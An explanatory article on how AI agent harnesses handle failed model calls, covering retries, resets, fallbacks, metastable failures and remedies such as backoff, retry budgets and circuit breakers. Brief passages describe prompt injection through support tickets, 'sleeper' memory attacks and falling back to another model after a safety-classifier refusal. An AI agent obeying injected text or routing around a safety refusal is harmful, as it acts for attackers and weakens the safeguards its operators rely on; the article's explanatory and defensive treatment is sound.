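# Retry, reset and fallback after refusals and failures in AI agent harnesses

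## What does an agent harness do when a model call fails?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, searching databases or sending messages. The model only turns text into more text. A separate program, the agent harness, builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, keeps the history and handles failures. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as everything in the agent except the base model, and attributes many agent failures to the harness rather than to the model's reasoning alone.

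Suppose a company runs an agent on its support inbox. The agent opens a ticket from a customer who cannot log in, reads the attached log file and looks up the account. The harness then calls the model a fourth time, to draft a reply, and the call fails. The harness can send the same request again, or change it first, for instance by asking for a shorter answer. It can drop part of the history, such as the log file, and continue. It can also send the request to another model, or stop and pass the ticket to a person.

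Retry, reset and fallback each suit some failures but are useless or harmful for others, and the harness may have little more than an error code to help it choose. A wrong choice can also cause problems that outlast the original fault. Retries can add to the overload that prompted them, creating a feedback loop that keeps the failure going after its trigger has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Text that the harness has saved can also make later runs fail.

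### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers the one inside Claude Code, a rival product. The two run essentially the same cycle, which in the support case looks like this:

1. **Build the context.** The harness gathers all the text for one call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the ticket, and whatever earlier steps have produced.
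2. **Call the model.** The harness sends the context to the provider's API, the interface through which programs use the model.
3. **Read the stop reason.** A completed response carries a short code for why the model stopped writing. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, "end_turn" means that the model has finished, "tool_use" that it is asking for a tool, and "max_tokens" that it ran into the length limit. If the request itself fails, the harness gets an error instead.
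4. **Run the tools.** The model has asked for the customer's account record, so the harness queries the database.
5. **Append the results.** The harness adds the model's reply and the account record to the end of the history.
6. **Call again.** The cycle returns to the second step with a longer context, and ends when a response contains no tool call.

Bolin notes that one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic sets no default limit on turns or spending in the developer kit built on Claude Code's loop, so the loop runs until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit.

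A harness handles a failed tool differently from a failed model call. When a tool fails, the harness can append the error message and let the model deal with it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses work together, examined ten pairs of runs with the same task and model in each pair. Models initiated 180 of the 192 responses to failure signals. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness had passed the failure back in a usable form. In one task, the model started the image editor GIMP in a way that left the program waiting for input forever. One harness had a time limit on commands, so the model got a message it could act on, and the run finished in 11 minutes. Another harness had no such limit, and the model never received a message.

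When a model call fails, the harness can't hand the error to the model, so it has to follow rules that its developers wrote in advance. In *Finding the Right Fit*, errors in the provider's response stream cut off turns in 25 of 62 runs that paired the Kimi model with a harness called PI. The paper scores these runs as failures and attributes them to the harness's resilience, not to the model's behaviour.

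### Why the harness replays the history

The model keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's API is stateless by default, so the client sends the full conversation with each request. Codex does the same. OpenAI offers a parameter that refers back to a previous response, but Bolin writes that Codex does not use it, mainly to keep requests stateless and to support customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. So in the support case, the fourth call includes the ticket, the log file, the account record and the model's first three replies.

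The total grows with the square of the number of calls. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a run of 100 calls sends about five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are distinct.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. When the start of a request exactly matches that of a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for the matching part. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens read from the cache on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $4 per million uncached. If anything in the cached part changes, the provider has to recompute everything from that point on, and by default the cache expires five minutes after its last use.

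Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2, 2026 introduce an exception to the replay. Message threads, a test feature, keep the conversation on Anthropic's server so that the client sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The provider, rather than the client, stores the earlier conversation, but that conversation is still part of the model's input.

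Because of replay, every later call includes anything the harness appends in the fifth step. If a line in the customer's log file makes the third call fail, the fourth and fiftieth calls will also contain that line unless something removes it. Restarting the program may not remove the line. For example, when a developer resumes a saved session in Anthropic's kit, the harness restores the full context, including the files the agent had read.

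### Retry, reset and fallback

A **retry** sends a failed request again. A plain retry leaves the request unchanged, so it can only help if something outside the request has changed. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the harness retries failures that may be temporary up to ten times, with increasing waits between attempts.

A harness can also change a setting before it retries. If the conversation plus the space reserved for the answer exceeds the model's limit, the same request would fail again, so Claude Code reserves less space and tries again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a similar rule in its table of one harness's failures and responses. If the error message includes a maximum output length, that harness resends the request once with that length.

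A **reset** removes some or all of the stored history before the next call but keeps the same model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires a reset before a conversation continues after a safety filter has stopped a response. The developer can remove or rephrase the turn that set off the filter, or clear the history entirely. Otherwise, the refusals continue. The agent loses what it had learned from the removed history. If the harness clears everything in the support case, the agent has to open the ticket and the log file again, which brings the problem back if the log file caused it. Editing an early turn also loses the cached computation from that point on.

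A **fallback** sends the request to another model, or hands the task to another procedure, after the first has failed or refused. It usually changes the model and keeps the context. Sources differ on what triggers a fallback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes fallback models for when the primary model is unavailable or returns an error. The server-side fallback in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* responds only to a safety filter's refusal and returns overloads and server errors to the harness, so a developer who relies on it alone has no fallback for outages.

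Some failures do not call for a retry, reset or fallback. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* rules out retries when the account has run out of credit or the plan does not include the model, because the person has to pay or pick another model. Claude Code also stops when a customer's own policy check denies a request. Anthropic explains that it does not try a fallback model because the denial concerns the content of the request, not the model.

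### Four causes of failure

The right response depends on the cause, and four causes need separate treatment.

A **transient error** is a failure whose cause may go away on its own, such as an overload, a rate limit or a dropped connection. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists status code 529 as a temporary overload. If the call to draft the reply fails with that code, the same request may well succeed a few minutes later, because the ticket and the history did not cause the failure.

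A **refusal** is a decision not to answer. A classifier refusal comes from a separate safety classifier, and the API reports it in a dedicated field. A model refusal comes from the model itself, which writes it as ordinary text. Suppose the customer's log file records a break-in and contains fragments of the attacker's code. Helping this customer is legitimate, but Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its classifier for cyber harm. Resending the same request to the same model will usually bring another refusal, however long the harness waits.

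**Injected content** is text from an untrusted source that enters the context and changes what the model or its classifiers do. For example, an attacker might include a line in a support ticket that tells the agent to approve a refund. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, assumes that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request and can act only through a document, message or service that the agent reads. These attacks can make the agent do the wrong thing without any error, because the call still completes with a normal stop reason.

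**Poisoned state** is stored history, memory or data that makes later calls fail whenever the harness loads it. A bug can cause it without any attacker. Recent Claude models return blocks of reasoning, which the harness must send back in later requests, and the API checks that nothing before such a block has changed since the model produced it. If a bug in the harness edits an earlier message, the API can reject the next request. Anthropic says that resending the same history fails even after the developer fixes the bug, because the history still contains the mismatch. The developer has to remove the offending block and all later reasoning blocks, or tell the API to drop the mismatched ones.

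These causes overlap. Text in a ticket can set off a safety classifier, by accident or by design, so that injected content causes a refusal. If the agent has also saved that text in its notes on the customer, the text is now poisoned state too. Research on agent memory covers most of this sequence. *MemoryDojo* models an agent's work as a series of sessions with one task each. Text injected in one session enters that session's record, the memory system may save it, and later sessions retrieve it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies "sleeper" attacks, in which the injected text at first only gets itself written into memory, then affects file handling or code execution in a future session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

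All three papers are about text that steers an agent, not text that makes its calls fail, but a memory system that saves and retrieves the first kind could do the same with the second. In the support case, the harness would receive only a refusal. It might switch models, get its draft and close the ticket, leaving the text that caused the refusal in the notes for the next time the customer writes.

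### Where state lives

How far a reset reaches depends on where the harmful text is. There are five places to look.

| Place | What it holds | When it reaches the model again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The full context for one call | When the harness resends it | Building a different request |
| Session history | Messages, tool calls and tool results | On every later call, and when the session resumes | Deleting the turn, or starting a new session |
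| Compacted summary | A shorter stand-in for older messages | On every call after the summary replaces them | Making a new summary from clean history, or starting a new session |
| Long-term memory | Instruction files and saved notes | In later sessions, at the start or when a search finds it | Deleting the entry |
| Outside sources | Tickets, files, web pages, databases | Whenever a tool reads them again | Correcting the source, or keeping the agent away from it |

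When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. This partial reset saves space but does not reliably remove the cause of a failure, since the summary can carry over the sentence that caused it. Compaction can also make that sentence harder to find. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's understanding of the original conversation. A developer cannot search that item for a suspect line or delete the line from it, so the practical choice is to go back to an earlier copy of the history or start again.

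Long-term memory is designed to survive a new session. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and includes its full text in every request. Anthropic recommends the file for lasting rules because compaction can lose instructions from early in a conversation. A harmful line in the file also persists through new sessions and compaction, and it reaches subagents, the helper agents that otherwise start with a fresh conversation.

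Resetting the harness's own records does not change outside sources. The company can delete the session, the summary and the agent's notes, but the ticket will still be in the inbox, and the next run will open it.

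## How can retries keep a system down after the first fault has gone?

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced the idea of a metastable failure and described it with three states:

- **Stable.** The load is low enough that the system recovers from a temporary overload by itself.
- **Vulnerable.** The load is higher. The system works normally, but a temporary overload can tip it into lasting failure.
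- **Metastable failure.** The system stays overloaded and finishes almost no useful work, although the original problem has gone.

The trigger is the event that causes a temporary overload, such as a burst of traffic or a broken network link. The sustaining effect is the feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), reviewing the paper on a personal blog, called it important but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

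### Retries in a web application

Bronson and colleagues give the example of a web application that queries a database. The database can answer 300 queries a second, and the application retries each failed query once.

Suppose the application sends 280 queries a second and a network fault then holds them up for ten seconds. When the fault ends, the delayed queries reach the database together with the new ones. The database falls behind, and queries wait so long that the application gives up on them and sends them again. Each query now produces two attempts, so the database receives 560 a second, almost twice what it can handle. The queue doesn't shrink, later queries time out as well, and the application retries those too. The database stays busy, but mostly with queries the application has already given up on.

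Repairing the network doesn't help, because the network is already working. Reducing the load helps only if it falls below 150 queries a second, so that the database receives fewer than 300 attempts a second and can start to catch up. At 200 queries a second, it still receives 400 attempts. At 140, it clears 20 queries a second from its backlog, so a backlog of 3,000 would take two and a half minutes to clear. At 50, it would take 15 seconds. Once queries succeed at the first attempt again, the application can go back to sending 280 a second.

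At 280 queries a second, the system can either work or fail, depending on what happened earlier. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of real outages, found that engineers usually try to fix the trigger first, probably because they mistake it for the root cause. In this example the trigger was a network fault, but the lasting cause is the combination of high load and retries. The same fault would have gone almost unnoticed at 100 queries a second, and at 280 a different disturbance could have had the same effect.

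### When is a system vulnerable?

To generalise the example, let C be the number of attempts a system can handle per second, L the number of new requests per second, and m the maximum number of attempts a client makes per request, including the first.

While the system is healthy, each request needs one attempt. The system receives L attempts a second and keeps up as long as L is less than C. When every attempt fails, each request leads to m attempts, so the system receives mL. It stays overloaded if mL is greater than C, which is the same as L being greater than C/m. The system is therefore vulnerable when both conditions hold:

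C/m < L < C

Suppose a system has capacity C and retries multiply its load by m. If its normal load is below C/m, it recovers once the trigger has gone. If the load is between C/m and C, retries can keep the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. Above C, it is overloaded even without a trigger. In the web application, C is 300 and m is 2, so the vulnerable range runs from 150 to 300.

The derivation assumes that a failed attempt takes the system as much work as a successful one. That is roughly true when the server does the work after the client has stopped waiting, but far from true when the server rejects a request immediately, which takes very little work.

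Huang and colleagues prove a more general version that also allows for a loss of capacity. The system never suffers a metastable failure if its load stays below a safe limit. That limit is the normal capacity divided by two factors, the most the failure can multiply the load and the most it can divide the capacity. Suppose retries double the load in the web application and a long queue also halves the database's speed. The safe limit is then 300 divided by 4, or 75 queries a second.

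To stay below this limit, the owner of the web application would have to leave half of the database's capacity unused, even without the slowdown. Bronson and colleagues observed that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient. Operators have the same incentive with caches, which keep copies of common answers. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that handles 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

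A vulnerable system may still survive many disturbances, because the trigger has to use up the spare capacity and last long enough for retries to build up. The spare capacity is only 20 queries a second at a load of 280, but 140 at a load of 160. Huang and colleagues showed how narrow the margin can be in a test on the MongoDB database. Clients made about 6,200 successful requests a second, gave up on an attempt after three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, successful requests fell by about 90%, and the database did not recover. It did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, when the cut was 78% instead of 80%, or when the load was about 30% lower.

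### Nested retries multiply

A request often passes through several programs, and each may have its own retry rule. An agent harness might call the model through an SDK, a library that handles the details of the provider's API, and the SDK might send its requests through a company gateway. Suppose each of the three makes up to three attempts. The gateway tries three times before it reports a failure to the SDK. Each SDK retry sets off up to three more attempts by the gateway, and each harness retry starts the SDK's attempts again. One model call, including the harness's retries, can therefore lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the provider.

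Each layer's retry limit looks modest to the developer who set it, but the combined total is reached only when everything fails, which is when the provider is least able to handle the extra requests. For example, Restate, a platform that runs agents and restarts their failed steps, works with the Vercel AI SDK, which has its own retries. When the SDK runs out of retries, Restate replays the call and the SDK starts again from the beginning. According to Restate's documentation, the two limits multiply, so limits of 3 and 2 allow "up to 6 attempts". The total may be higher. The SDK's setting is called "maxRetries", and if it counts only retries after the first attempt, the total is nine.

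Other default retry limits are high enough to matter on their own. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that OpenAI's Python SDK retries twice by default, for a total of three attempts. Claude Code's limit of ten retries allows eleven. The table shows how low the load would have to be for the system to recover if every client used the same setting and every failed attempt put as much load on the server as a successful one.

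| Retry setting | Most attempts per call | Load must be below this share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 100% |
| One retry, as in the web application | 2 | 50% |
| OpenAI's Python SDK, default | 3 | 33% |
| Claude Code, full ten retries | 11 | 9% |
| Three layers of three attempts | 27 | 4% |

These are worst cases, and the figure for Claude Code is probably too pessimistic, since an overloaded provider can reject calls using few resources. With no cap on retries, no load is safe. The next section covers how much it helps to wait between attempts and to set shared limits on retries.

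### What real outages look like

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how common these failures were outside Facebook, where Bronson and colleagues got their examples. They searched public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies, more than 600 according to a conference talk (Huang, 2022). They looked for a temporary trigger, a mechanism that made the problem worse and kept it going, and typical remedies such as turning away traffic. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations.

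Retries sustained the outage in more than half of the 21 public cases. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, were a trigger in about 45% of the cases, and about 35% involved a burst of load. Many had more than one trigger. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover.

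These shares describe severe outages for which the operators published a report. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers relied on judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. The survey is good evidence that retries often help sustain serious outages, but we can't tell from it how often a retry rule does harm.

Huang and colleagues also extended the framework based on these cases. A trigger can add load or remove capacity, as when a software update makes every request slower. The sustaining effect can also do either. Retries add load by increasing the number of requests. At Spotify, extra logging for timed-out requests added load by making each of those requests take more work. Other loops reduce the remaining capacity.

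The Twitter case belongs to the last group and doesn't depend on retries. It involved garbage collection, in which a program pauses its normal work to free memory it no longer needs. During a load test on a busy day, requests began to queue at a core service. The waiting requests kept more data in memory, so garbage collection took longer, which slowed the requests and made the queue grow further. Operators reduced the load several times. At one point the load was more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service met its target again only after the operators restarted it.

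Similar incidents happened many times at Twitter. Engineers sped up other services, changed memory settings or added servers, depending on which symptom they noticed. Each change made the service less vulnerable, but none removed the loop. Huang and colleagues later reproduced the loop in a small Java program, so a controlled experiment supports their explanation as well as correlations from the live service.

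### Can engineers predict these failures?

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to find vulnerable settings before they cause an outage. Testing every combination of load, queue size and retry limit on a real service would take far too long, so the method starts with a mathematical model that gives approximate answers in seconds. Engineers then check the most worrying settings in a simulation that takes minutes, followed by an emulation on real cloud machines that takes hours. Finally, they run a few stress tests on the service itself.

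The main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. With up to six attempts per request, the server is vulnerable at loads above 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second, so it is vulnerable even though it normally uses only half its capacity. In the simulation, the load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server is still stuck half an hour later if its queue can hold 150 requests, but it recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

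The difference comes from the timeout. A request behind 150 others waits about 15 seconds, long after the client has given up, but one behind 35 others waits three and a half seconds, so its answer arrives in time and the client doesn't retry. In the mathematical model, the tipping point is a queue of about 40 with at least 30 requests waiting to retry. That queue is close to the 50 requests the server can finish within one timeout. So a lasting failure is possible when C/m < L < C, but whether it happens depends partly on queue size and timeouts.

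The method's mathematical model becomes less accurate as retries multiply, which is when accuracy matters most. The share of retries was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They also write that service operators see little practical value in any of the predictions until a test on the real system confirms them. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) also examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies can lead to retry storms, which are overloads that retries sustain.

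### A strict and a broad definition

All the cases so far are overloads, but Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues argue in *Modeling Metastability* (2025) that load spikes, drops in capacity and retry storms are "at most a small part" of metastable behaviour. They base this on a definition that doesn't mention overload. A system that has been through a disturbance is in a metastable state if some continuing input, given from then on to both it and a fresh copy, would make their outputs keep differing forever.

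The paper applies the definition to a small model of a retry storm. The server handles three requests per round. When more than four requests are waiting, some time out, and clients resend up to three per round. After a spike of ten requests, the server handles three requests and receives three retries each round, so its queue never empties, even if no new requests arrive. This happens only if retries are unlimited. With a cap on attempts, the server would eventually clear its backlog if no new requests arrived.

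In another of the paper's systems, a large enough input starts a pulse that returns every second round forever. The researchers say they have seen such oscillations in their own data centres. They also prove that every metastable state in their model needs a feedback loop, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. But a loop alone doesn't make a system metastable. An ordinary queue has one, because its length depends on its length a moment earlier, and it still drains normally.

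*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults from failures. A metastable fault is a design weakness in which each component's attempt to recover from a shock disturbs another component, and the disturbances form a cycle. A failure follows only if the order and timing of events let the disturbances overwhelm the recovery. In the paper's retry example, a server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. After a large enough surge, it spends more and more of its time answering retries of requests it has already answered. New requests wait behind them, time out and produce more retries. The researchers conclude that both the volume of retries and the order in which the server handles its queue matter. In another case, from a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

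There are thus two definitions in use:

- **Strict:** a metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself through work amplification. Failure creates extra work, or makes the same work cost more of the remaining capacity, and this causes more failure. Isaacs and colleagues use this definition when they speak of a "self-sustaining congestive collapse".
- **Broad:** a metastable failure is any bad state that a feedback loop maintains after the trigger has gone, whether or not anything is overloaded.

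The evidence doesn't show how much the strict definition leaves out. The claim that overload is a small part of the whole comes from the researchers' experience with one very large system, and they give no counts. The survey by Huang and colleagues can't test the claim, because they looked for degraded performance and remedies such as load reduction, and would probably have missed an oscillation. The choice of definition matters for agents because only the broad one could cover a failure in which stored text makes every later run fail on a server with plenty of capacity.

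### What changes with model providers

The theory comes from databases and web services, where a request often takes a fraction of a second. A call to a language model can take minutes, so an abandoned attempt can waste a lot of computing. Zhang and Wang measured the effect on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on graphics processors. Their prompts were about 12,000 tokens long, and clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270%.

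Without retries, the server recovered in eight to nine minutes. This is roughly the expected time, because the burst left about three minutes of work at full speed and only 40% of capacity was free to clear it. With retries, and with the server still working on abandoned calls, clients received no answer to any call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. The same happened with all three models tested. This fits the condition derived above, since the safe limit with four attempts per call is 25% of capacity and the load was 60%. Four attempts at every call would require 240% of capacity.

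Stopping work on abandoned calls did not restore service in any run with retries on. Between 12% and 38% of the calls that arrived after the burst got an answer. In the model that the researchers traced in detail, 79% to 85% of the prompt processing went to calls that the server later cancelled. The retries that the server ran had typically waited in the queue for nearly the full two-minute timeout, so the server began processing the prompt less than half a second before the client gave up, then discarded the work.

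The experiment used artificial traffic, a single processor and a strict timeout. By default, OpenAI's Python SDK times out only after 600 seconds without new data, so a response that keeps arriving in pieces does not time out, however long the whole call takes. With that setting, a similar burst would cause fewer timeouts and so fewer retries.

Agents add to the problem because they make many calls per task. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed 216 recorded agent tasks with 7,108 calls in total, about 33 per task. If 1% of calls failed and nothing retried them, about 28% of tasks of that length would hit at least one failure, so a harness has good reason to retry. But if an outer program restarts the whole task when the thirtieth call fails, it also repeats the 29 calls that succeeded.

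Lu and colleagues found that a server running agent tasks can suffer a metastable failure even without retries. An agent normally waits for one answer before it makes the next call, which limits its request rate, but not enough to prevent the failure. In their tasks, 98% of a typical prompt repeated the previous call, so prompt caching saved the server most of the work. They doubled the arrival rate of new tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to normal. The extra tasks filled the cache and pushed out data that other tasks still needed. The server had to recompute that data, so every task took longer, and more unfinished tasks competed for the cache as new ones kept arriving.

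Before the surge, the server was using a twelfth of its prompt-processing capacity, and the first token of an answer typically arrived in 0.2 seconds. Afterwards it took about a minute. Among tasks that started in the next hour, the number completed to the researchers' standard fell from 138 to 17. A smaller surge, of 33%, did no lasting damage. In a separate run with a burst of short tasks, the researchers ended all the extra tasks at once and service recovered within two minutes, which is strong evidence that the accumulated tasks were sustaining the failure. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) supports this, reporting that suspending work already in progress ended the degraded state far more reliably than turning away new work.

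In Huang and colleagues' terms, this is a loss of capacity, and it fits the strict definition. It also means that even a harness without retries can be part of a metastable failure.

A provider divides its machines among models, so C in the condition above is the capacity behind one model, which may be far smaller than the provider's total. A model can therefore be in its vulnerable range while the provider has idle machines elsewhere. On February 10, 2026, one group of servers for GPT-5.2 had less capacity than expected, and paying ChatGPT users saw errors for about 105 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reported that it turned away some traffic, moved machines to the affected group and disabled certain retries to keep them from amplifying the load.

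Two other incident reports describe retries that made an outage worse. On February 3, 2026, a faulty configuration change caused errors across ChatGPT, including failed logins. OpenAI (2026) disabled the faulty feature at about 1:01 PM, and most regions recovered within minutes. In one region, however, retries after failed logins had overloaded other services and slowed the distribution of configuration changes. OpenAI called this a "feedback loop" that slowed recovery, and the region didn't return to normal until about 3:05 PM. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the two-hour delay the retries caused.

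The outage of April 20, 2026, is closer to the strict definition. A temporary disruption hit the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and that system had too little spare capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), the system's "retry, caching, and routing behavior" then amplified the overload and prevented a graceful recovery. Engineers had to reduce the load, shift traffic and restore overloaded services before ChatGPT fully recovered, about 100 minutes after the outage began. Some Codex users could not log in.

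The harmful retries in both outages involved logins and authorisation. Neither report describes agent harnesses that kept a model's own servers overloaded by repeating model calls. The best evidence for that effect is still experimental.

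## What do backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers prevent?

Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers are standard ways to keep retries from prolonging an outage. Backoff makes a client wait before it tries again, a retry budget limits how many retries it may send, and a circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. All three come from web services, where a failed call is usually a sign of trouble at the server. A model's refusal usually doesn't indicate server trouble, so a harness can't adopt these devices unchanged.

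### Exponential backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, the wait doubles after each failed attempt. By default, Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, waits 4 seconds after the first failure, then 8, 16, 32 and 64, and gives up when the sixth attempt fails. By then the agent has spent 124 seconds waiting. Doubling soon produces very long waits, so most implementations set a cap.

Doubling does nothing to separate clients that failed together. If an outage cuts off 1,000 agents at the same moment, all 1,000 try again 4 seconds later, and those that fail try again together 8 seconds after that. Jitter makes the wait random. In the version known as full jitter, the client picks a wait between zero and the exponential limit:

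wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2ⁿ))

Here n is the number of retries so far, starting from zero. The formula comes from Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, an article for Amazon Web Services (AWS), and elasticdog's *Full Jitter* quotes it. With a base of 4 seconds, the 1,000 agents spread their first retries over 4 seconds, or about 250 a second. An agent that uses all five retries waits 62 seconds on average instead of 124. Strands applies full jitter by default in its TypeScript version, but its documentation describes no jitter setting for Python.

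Clients that start at different times can also become synchronised. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, cites a simulation by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems on a network gradually synchronised and then caused bursts of traffic. Adding randomness stopped the synchronisation.

The main objection to backoff is that it may only postpone the load. Suppose every retry in the web application from the previous section waits ten seconds. The load is lower for the first ten seconds of an outage, but then the database receives 280 new queries a second plus 280 retries from ten seconds earlier, for a total of 560 again. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) adds that the waiting retries form a hidden queue, which can delay recovery.

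Backoff reduces load when the waiting client would otherwise have sent more calls. Suppose 100 workers each make one-second calls, one after another. If every call fails and each worker waits nine seconds before the next one, the total falls from 100 calls a second to 10. A single agent run behaves like one of these workers. If ten agents take a company's support tickets from a queue, backoff therefore reduces their total call rate during an outage. If the company instead starts a new agent for every ticket, new calls keep arriving however long the earlier agents wait.

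Brooker still recommends backoff for short overloads, roughly those that last no longer than clients are willing to wait. Longer overloads require a limit on the number of retries.

### Retry budgets

Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter in the company's site reliability book, combines two limits on retries. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client sends retries only while they make up less than 10% of its requests. Few requests need a retry when only a few servers are overloaded, so if many do, the whole data centre is probably overloaded and retries are unlikely to help.

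Brooker's budget, as quoted in jmason.ie's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), instead gives each client a token bucket with a maximum size. A successful call might add 0.1 token, and a retry might remove one. When the bucket holds less than one token, the client doesn't retry.

Both are 10% budgets, but they behave differently in a total outage. Suppose a harness makes 100 new calls a second, every call fails for ten minutes, and the bucket starts with 100 tokens.

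| Retry rule | Attempts per second | Attempts in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 100 | 60,000 |
| Up to three attempts, no budget | 300 | 180,000 |
| Up to three attempts, retries limited to 10% of requests | About 110 | About 66,000 |
| Up to three attempts, tokens earned from successes | 100, once the bucket is empty | 60,100 |

The bucket is empty after about a second and doesn't refill until calls succeed again. Google's clients keep sending some retries because their allowance depends on requests, which continue during the outage. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a third variant, which AWS added to its SDK in 2016, where the client retries at a fixed rate once the tokens run out.

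The difference between a percentage budget and a token bucket can determine whether a system recovers. The web application sends 280 new queries a second to a database that can handle 300. A retry budget of 10% of requests allows 308 attempts a second, so the database stays overloaded. An empty token bucket blocks retries, so the database receives only the 280 new queries and can slowly catch up.

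In normal operation, the token bucket hardly restricts retries. If 2% of the 100 calls fail, successes add almost ten tokens a second and retries use about two. But a budget also blocks useful retries when failures are frequent and random. If 30% of attempts fail independently, allowing three attempts per call would let 97% of calls succeed, but the bucket allows only seven or eight retries a second, so about 75% succeed.

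A retry budget also can't prevent overload when new requests alone exceed a server's capacity. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. Clients retry the 100 failures a second later, so the load rises to 10,200, then 10,300 and so on. The chapter suggests limiting each process's retries, for example to 60 a minute. With one process retrying, that would hold the load at about 10,101 requests a second, but the server would still have to reject about 100 of them.

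To reduce new requests, Google's clients count the requests they attempted and the requests the server accepted over the last two minutes. Once attempts reach twice the number accepted, the clients start rejecting some requests themselves, without sending them. Google reports that even in large overloads, its servers then reject only about one request for each one they process.

Budgets also need to work across layers. Google allows only the layer directly above the overloaded one to retry. That layer then passes up an error that means "don't retry". In the earlier example of a harness, an SDK and a gateway with three attempts each, this would reduce the worst case from 27 requests to three.

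### Circuit breakers

Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the circuit breaker. The book came out in 2007, and Nygard (2018), in *Release It!, 2nd Edition*, extended it to cloud software. Fowler's breaker is a small piece of code wrapped around a call, with three states:

- **Closed.** Calls go through. The breaker counts failures, and a success sets the count back to zero. In Fowler's example, the breaker opens when the count reaches five.
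- **Open.** Every call gets an immediate error, without reaching the service, until a timer runs out.
- **Half-open.** The breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

Other breakers use a failure rate instead of a count. By default, SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, part of a Java library, opens when half of the last 20 calls have failed. It then waits five seconds before trying one call.

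Suppose a harness with these settings makes ten calls a second and the provider fails completely for a minute. Ten calls fail in the first second and the breaker opens. The breaker then lets one trial call through every five seconds, or 11 before the provider recovers. The provider receives 21 calls during the outage instead of 600, and the harness resumes normal calls within five seconds of the recovery. The harness also avoids waiting for hundreds of calls to time out. A retry budget can't prevent those waits because it lets every first attempt through.

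Retries make this breaker open after fewer failed requests, because SmallRye counts each attempt separately. If four requests each fail three times, the breaker counts 12 failures, which is enough to open it.

### Objections to circuit breakers

Circuit breakers can turn a partial outage into a full one. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) imagines a database that stores names from A to H on one server, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. A convention for people named Aaron overloads the A–H server. If each server normally gets a third of the traffic and every call to A–H fails, the overall failure rate is 33%. A breaker with a 50% threshold stays closed and lets all calls through. With a 10% threshold, which an article from IEEE gives as an example, the breaker opens and also blocks calls for names such as Jane and Tracy, whose servers are working.

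Separate breakers for each part would solve the problem if the client knew which part a call would reach. Brooker argues that clients usually don't know enough about a service's inner workings, and mostly shouldn't know them. Agent harnesses know slightly more, because they choose which model to call, but they can't see which group of servers will answer.

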